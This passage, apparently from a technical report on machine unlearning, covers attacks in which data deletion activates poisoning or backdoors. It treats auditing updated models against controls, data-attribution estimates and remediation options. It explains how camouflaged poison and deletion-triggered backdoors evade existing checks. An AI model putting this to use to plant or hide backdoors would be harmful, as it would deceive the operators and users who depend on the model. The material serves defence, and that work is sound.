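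A new version of a language model also loses some correct answers, even when it is better on average. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) describe a question about the loudest animal on Earth, for which Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale and its successor chose the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs of such errors, including low confidence and large differences between the two versions' probabilities, but none worked best for every task and update. An operator therefore can't rely on any single one of these signs to find the answers that a deletion has damaged.

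### An example with 10,000 test cases

Suppose the test set has ten classes of 1,000 images each, and retrained models vary as much as Bhojanapalli and colleagues' models did on CIFAR-10. The table compares an ordinary retraining with two harmful deletions.

| Result of the update | Correct answers | Answers that differ from a control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary variation only | About 9,397, give or take 11 | About 572 |
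| 100 extra errors in one class | About 9,297 | Up to about 672 |
| One targeted image mislabelled | About 9,396 | About 573 |

The 100 extra errors are easy to detect because they lower the total number of correct answers by about nine standard deviations. The loss is even clearer within the affected class, where correct answers fall from about 940 to 840. If errors varied independently, the standard deviation within one class would be only three or four images. In practice it will be larger, because a model that tends to answer "horse" will mislabel several deer at once, but its size can be measured from the controls.

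If the targeted image is in the test set, an error on it changes overall accuracy by 0.01 points, a small fraction of the ordinary variation. The image is unlikely to be there if the attacker chose it privately. The operator can find the error only if the target, or something very like it, is on the sensitive list.

Comparing one updated model with one control isn't enough, because ordinary churn of 2.6 per cent would change about 13 answers in a set of 500 sensitive images that the old model classified correctly. The operator can separate these changes from a real effect by training five updated models and five controls, then looking for images that at least three of the updated models get wrong and the controls get right. If every image had an independent 2.6 per cent chance of changing in each run, fewer than one audit in ten would produce a false alarm. An attack that fools 80 per cent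 of retrained models would fool at least three of the five 94 per cent of the time.

Real images differ in how stable they are, so these figures are only a guide. An image whose classification also changes in the controls is probably a borderline case, which the operator should check by hand. The ten training runs are practical for a small classifier, since they would take 7.5 hours at the 45 minutes per run that Di and colleagues reported. For a large language model, ten runs would usually be practical only for fine-tuning.

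### Estimating the effect of a deletion in advance

An operator can also estimate what would happen if a contributor's data disappeared, before that contributor asks for anything. The most direct form of this trial deletion is to retrain without the data, but the cost rises quickly when there are many contributors. To measure the effects of removing 50 single examples from a small language model, *LoRIF* (2026) used 50 random starting points and trained one full model and 50 reduced ones for each:

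50 × (1 + 50) = 2,550 training runs

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, replace most of this retraining with a calculation. They choose one test case and differentiate the model's loss on it backwards through the entire training run. This gives each training example i a number, gᵢ, which describes how the loss would respond if that example counted slightly more. The predicted effect of deleting a group of examples is then a simple sum:

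change in loss ≈ −(sum of gᵢ over the deleted examples)

When random 1 per cent subsets of CIFAR-10 were removed, the predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results of actual retraining, compared with only 0.25 for earlier methods. For a language model with two billion weights, trained on examples of instructions and answers, the correlation was 0.97.

For each test case, trial deletion takes about as much computation as training the model. With 50 sensitive cases, the operator needs the computation of about 50 training runs, after which it can estimate the effect of deleting any account's data by adding up numbers. Retraining without each of 10,000 accounts would take 10,000 runs. For a single request, though, retraining takes less computation, and the operator can check every test case on the retrained model. Trial deletion is therefore most useful for finding out in advance which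 accounts could change a sensitive answer.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) presents two methods that reduce the computation needed when there are many test cases. One backward calculation can measure any weighted combination of cases, so the methods measure a few informative combinations and estimate the individual effects from those. Both methods outperformed the alternatives on an image classifier and on a language model with 92 million weights. The security risk is that the estimates may be least accurate for a target that has little in common with the other cases.

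The sum also assumes that examples act separately. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that such estimates count near-duplicates too heavily. Camouflage works by counteracting poison, and deleting all the camouflage may change the model much more than the individual effects suggest. Ilyas and Engstrom tested their calculation on random subsets, but an attacker's data aren't a random subset. The calculation also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard procedures have to be adapted first. A large predicted effect is a good reason to examine an account, but an account with a small predicted effect may still be part of an attack.

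### Defences designed for these attacks

Few defences appear to target deletion-activated attacks specifically, and researchers have only partly tested those that do. Jasiorski and colleagues did not test healing against hidden poison, and camouflage developed later largely evaded the check that Zhang, Tan and colleagues run on pictures named in deletion requests. An attacker might also get around the limit that Chen and colleagues place on federated updates.

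*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* expresses the belief that no defence can fully prevent an attack whose deletion request contains only legitimate data. That is reasonable for defences that filter requests, since such a request contains nothing suspicious. A behaviour audit could still detect the attack's effect, because it examines the updated model. But a backdoor appears only on images with the trigger, which the operator doesn't know, so a sensitive list of ordinary images would miss it.

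Nobody seems to have tested whether comparison with control models detects camouflaged poisoning or a deletion-activated backdoor. The calculations above suggest it should work for targets on the list, but its real detection rate is unknown.

### When the updated model fails

If the updated model fails a test, the operator may want to go back to the old model, which is still influenced by the data that the operator had to delete. The operator can keep using the old model if it is anonymous in the legal sense. Otherwise, going back undoes the deletion, just as restoring a back-up does if nobody reapplies the earlier erasures.

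Using the old model for only some questions raises the same problem. Sheng and Lu suggest sending only risky questions to the previous version, which is sensible after an ordinary update. After a deletion, however, this means still using a model trained on the requester's data.

An operator may have an even older version, from before the requester contributed any data. Using it would respect this person's request, but it may have been trained on data that other people have since had deleted. Each remaining option solves only part of the problem.

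| Response | Does it stop the attack? | Are the deleted data out of the model in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the release | Yes, until the release | No |
| Keep the old model and filter its outputs | Yes, while the old model stays in use | No, the filter only hides them |
| Release the new model and filter its outputs | Only for known targets | Yes |
| Remove the suspected poison too and retrain | Yes, if the operator finds enough of it | Yes |

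Delaying the release is the simplest choice, but the legal deadline limits how long the operator can wait. Filtering the old model's outputs can protect the requester in the meantime. If the operator releases the new model, human moderators can review pictures that resemble the failed case. That would protect the politician in the moderation example, but not a target that the audit missed.

*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) describes a filter for language models that uses both the original and the updated model. The original model drafts an answer, and the system compares the probabilities the two models assign to its words. If the original assigns the answer a much higher probability than the updated model does, the answer probably draws on deleted material, so the system rejects it and tries again. Since the original model writes the answers, a harmful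 update should damage them less, although Tiwary and colleagues did not test this. The drawback is that the original model, which still contains all the deleted data, has to stay in operation.

Removing the suspected poison is the only option that deals with the cause. The failed test means the search needs much less computation, because the operator now knows which case to investigate. One backward calculation on that case takes about as much computation as a training run and ranks all the remaining examples by how strongly they push the model towards the wrong answer. *Delta-Influence* (2024) also uses influence functions to find and unlearn poison, including poison made with the gradient-matching method from *Witches' Brew*. The operator doesn't have to prove bad faith, since it can normally leave any picture out of its training data.

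The search has to find most of the poison. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) notes that full retraining brings a backdoor back if unidentified poison remains in the data. Its method instead alters the existing model and is meant for cases where the operator has found only some of the poison. It lowered accuracy by 1.41 per cent on average, compared with 5.68 per cent for the method it builds on. However, approximate removal is unreliable in general. *Position* cites experiments in which researchers used existing methods to unlearn only poison, and the harmful behaviour often remained.

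An operator that has the resources to retrain should therefore use the time before the deadline to look for the poisoned examples, while filtering the old model's outputs. It can then retrain without the data it was asked to delete or the suspicious examples, and repeat the behaviour audit. If the new model still fails when the deadline arrives, the operator can release it with human review for the cases that failed, or switch off the affected feature until it has a model that passes.
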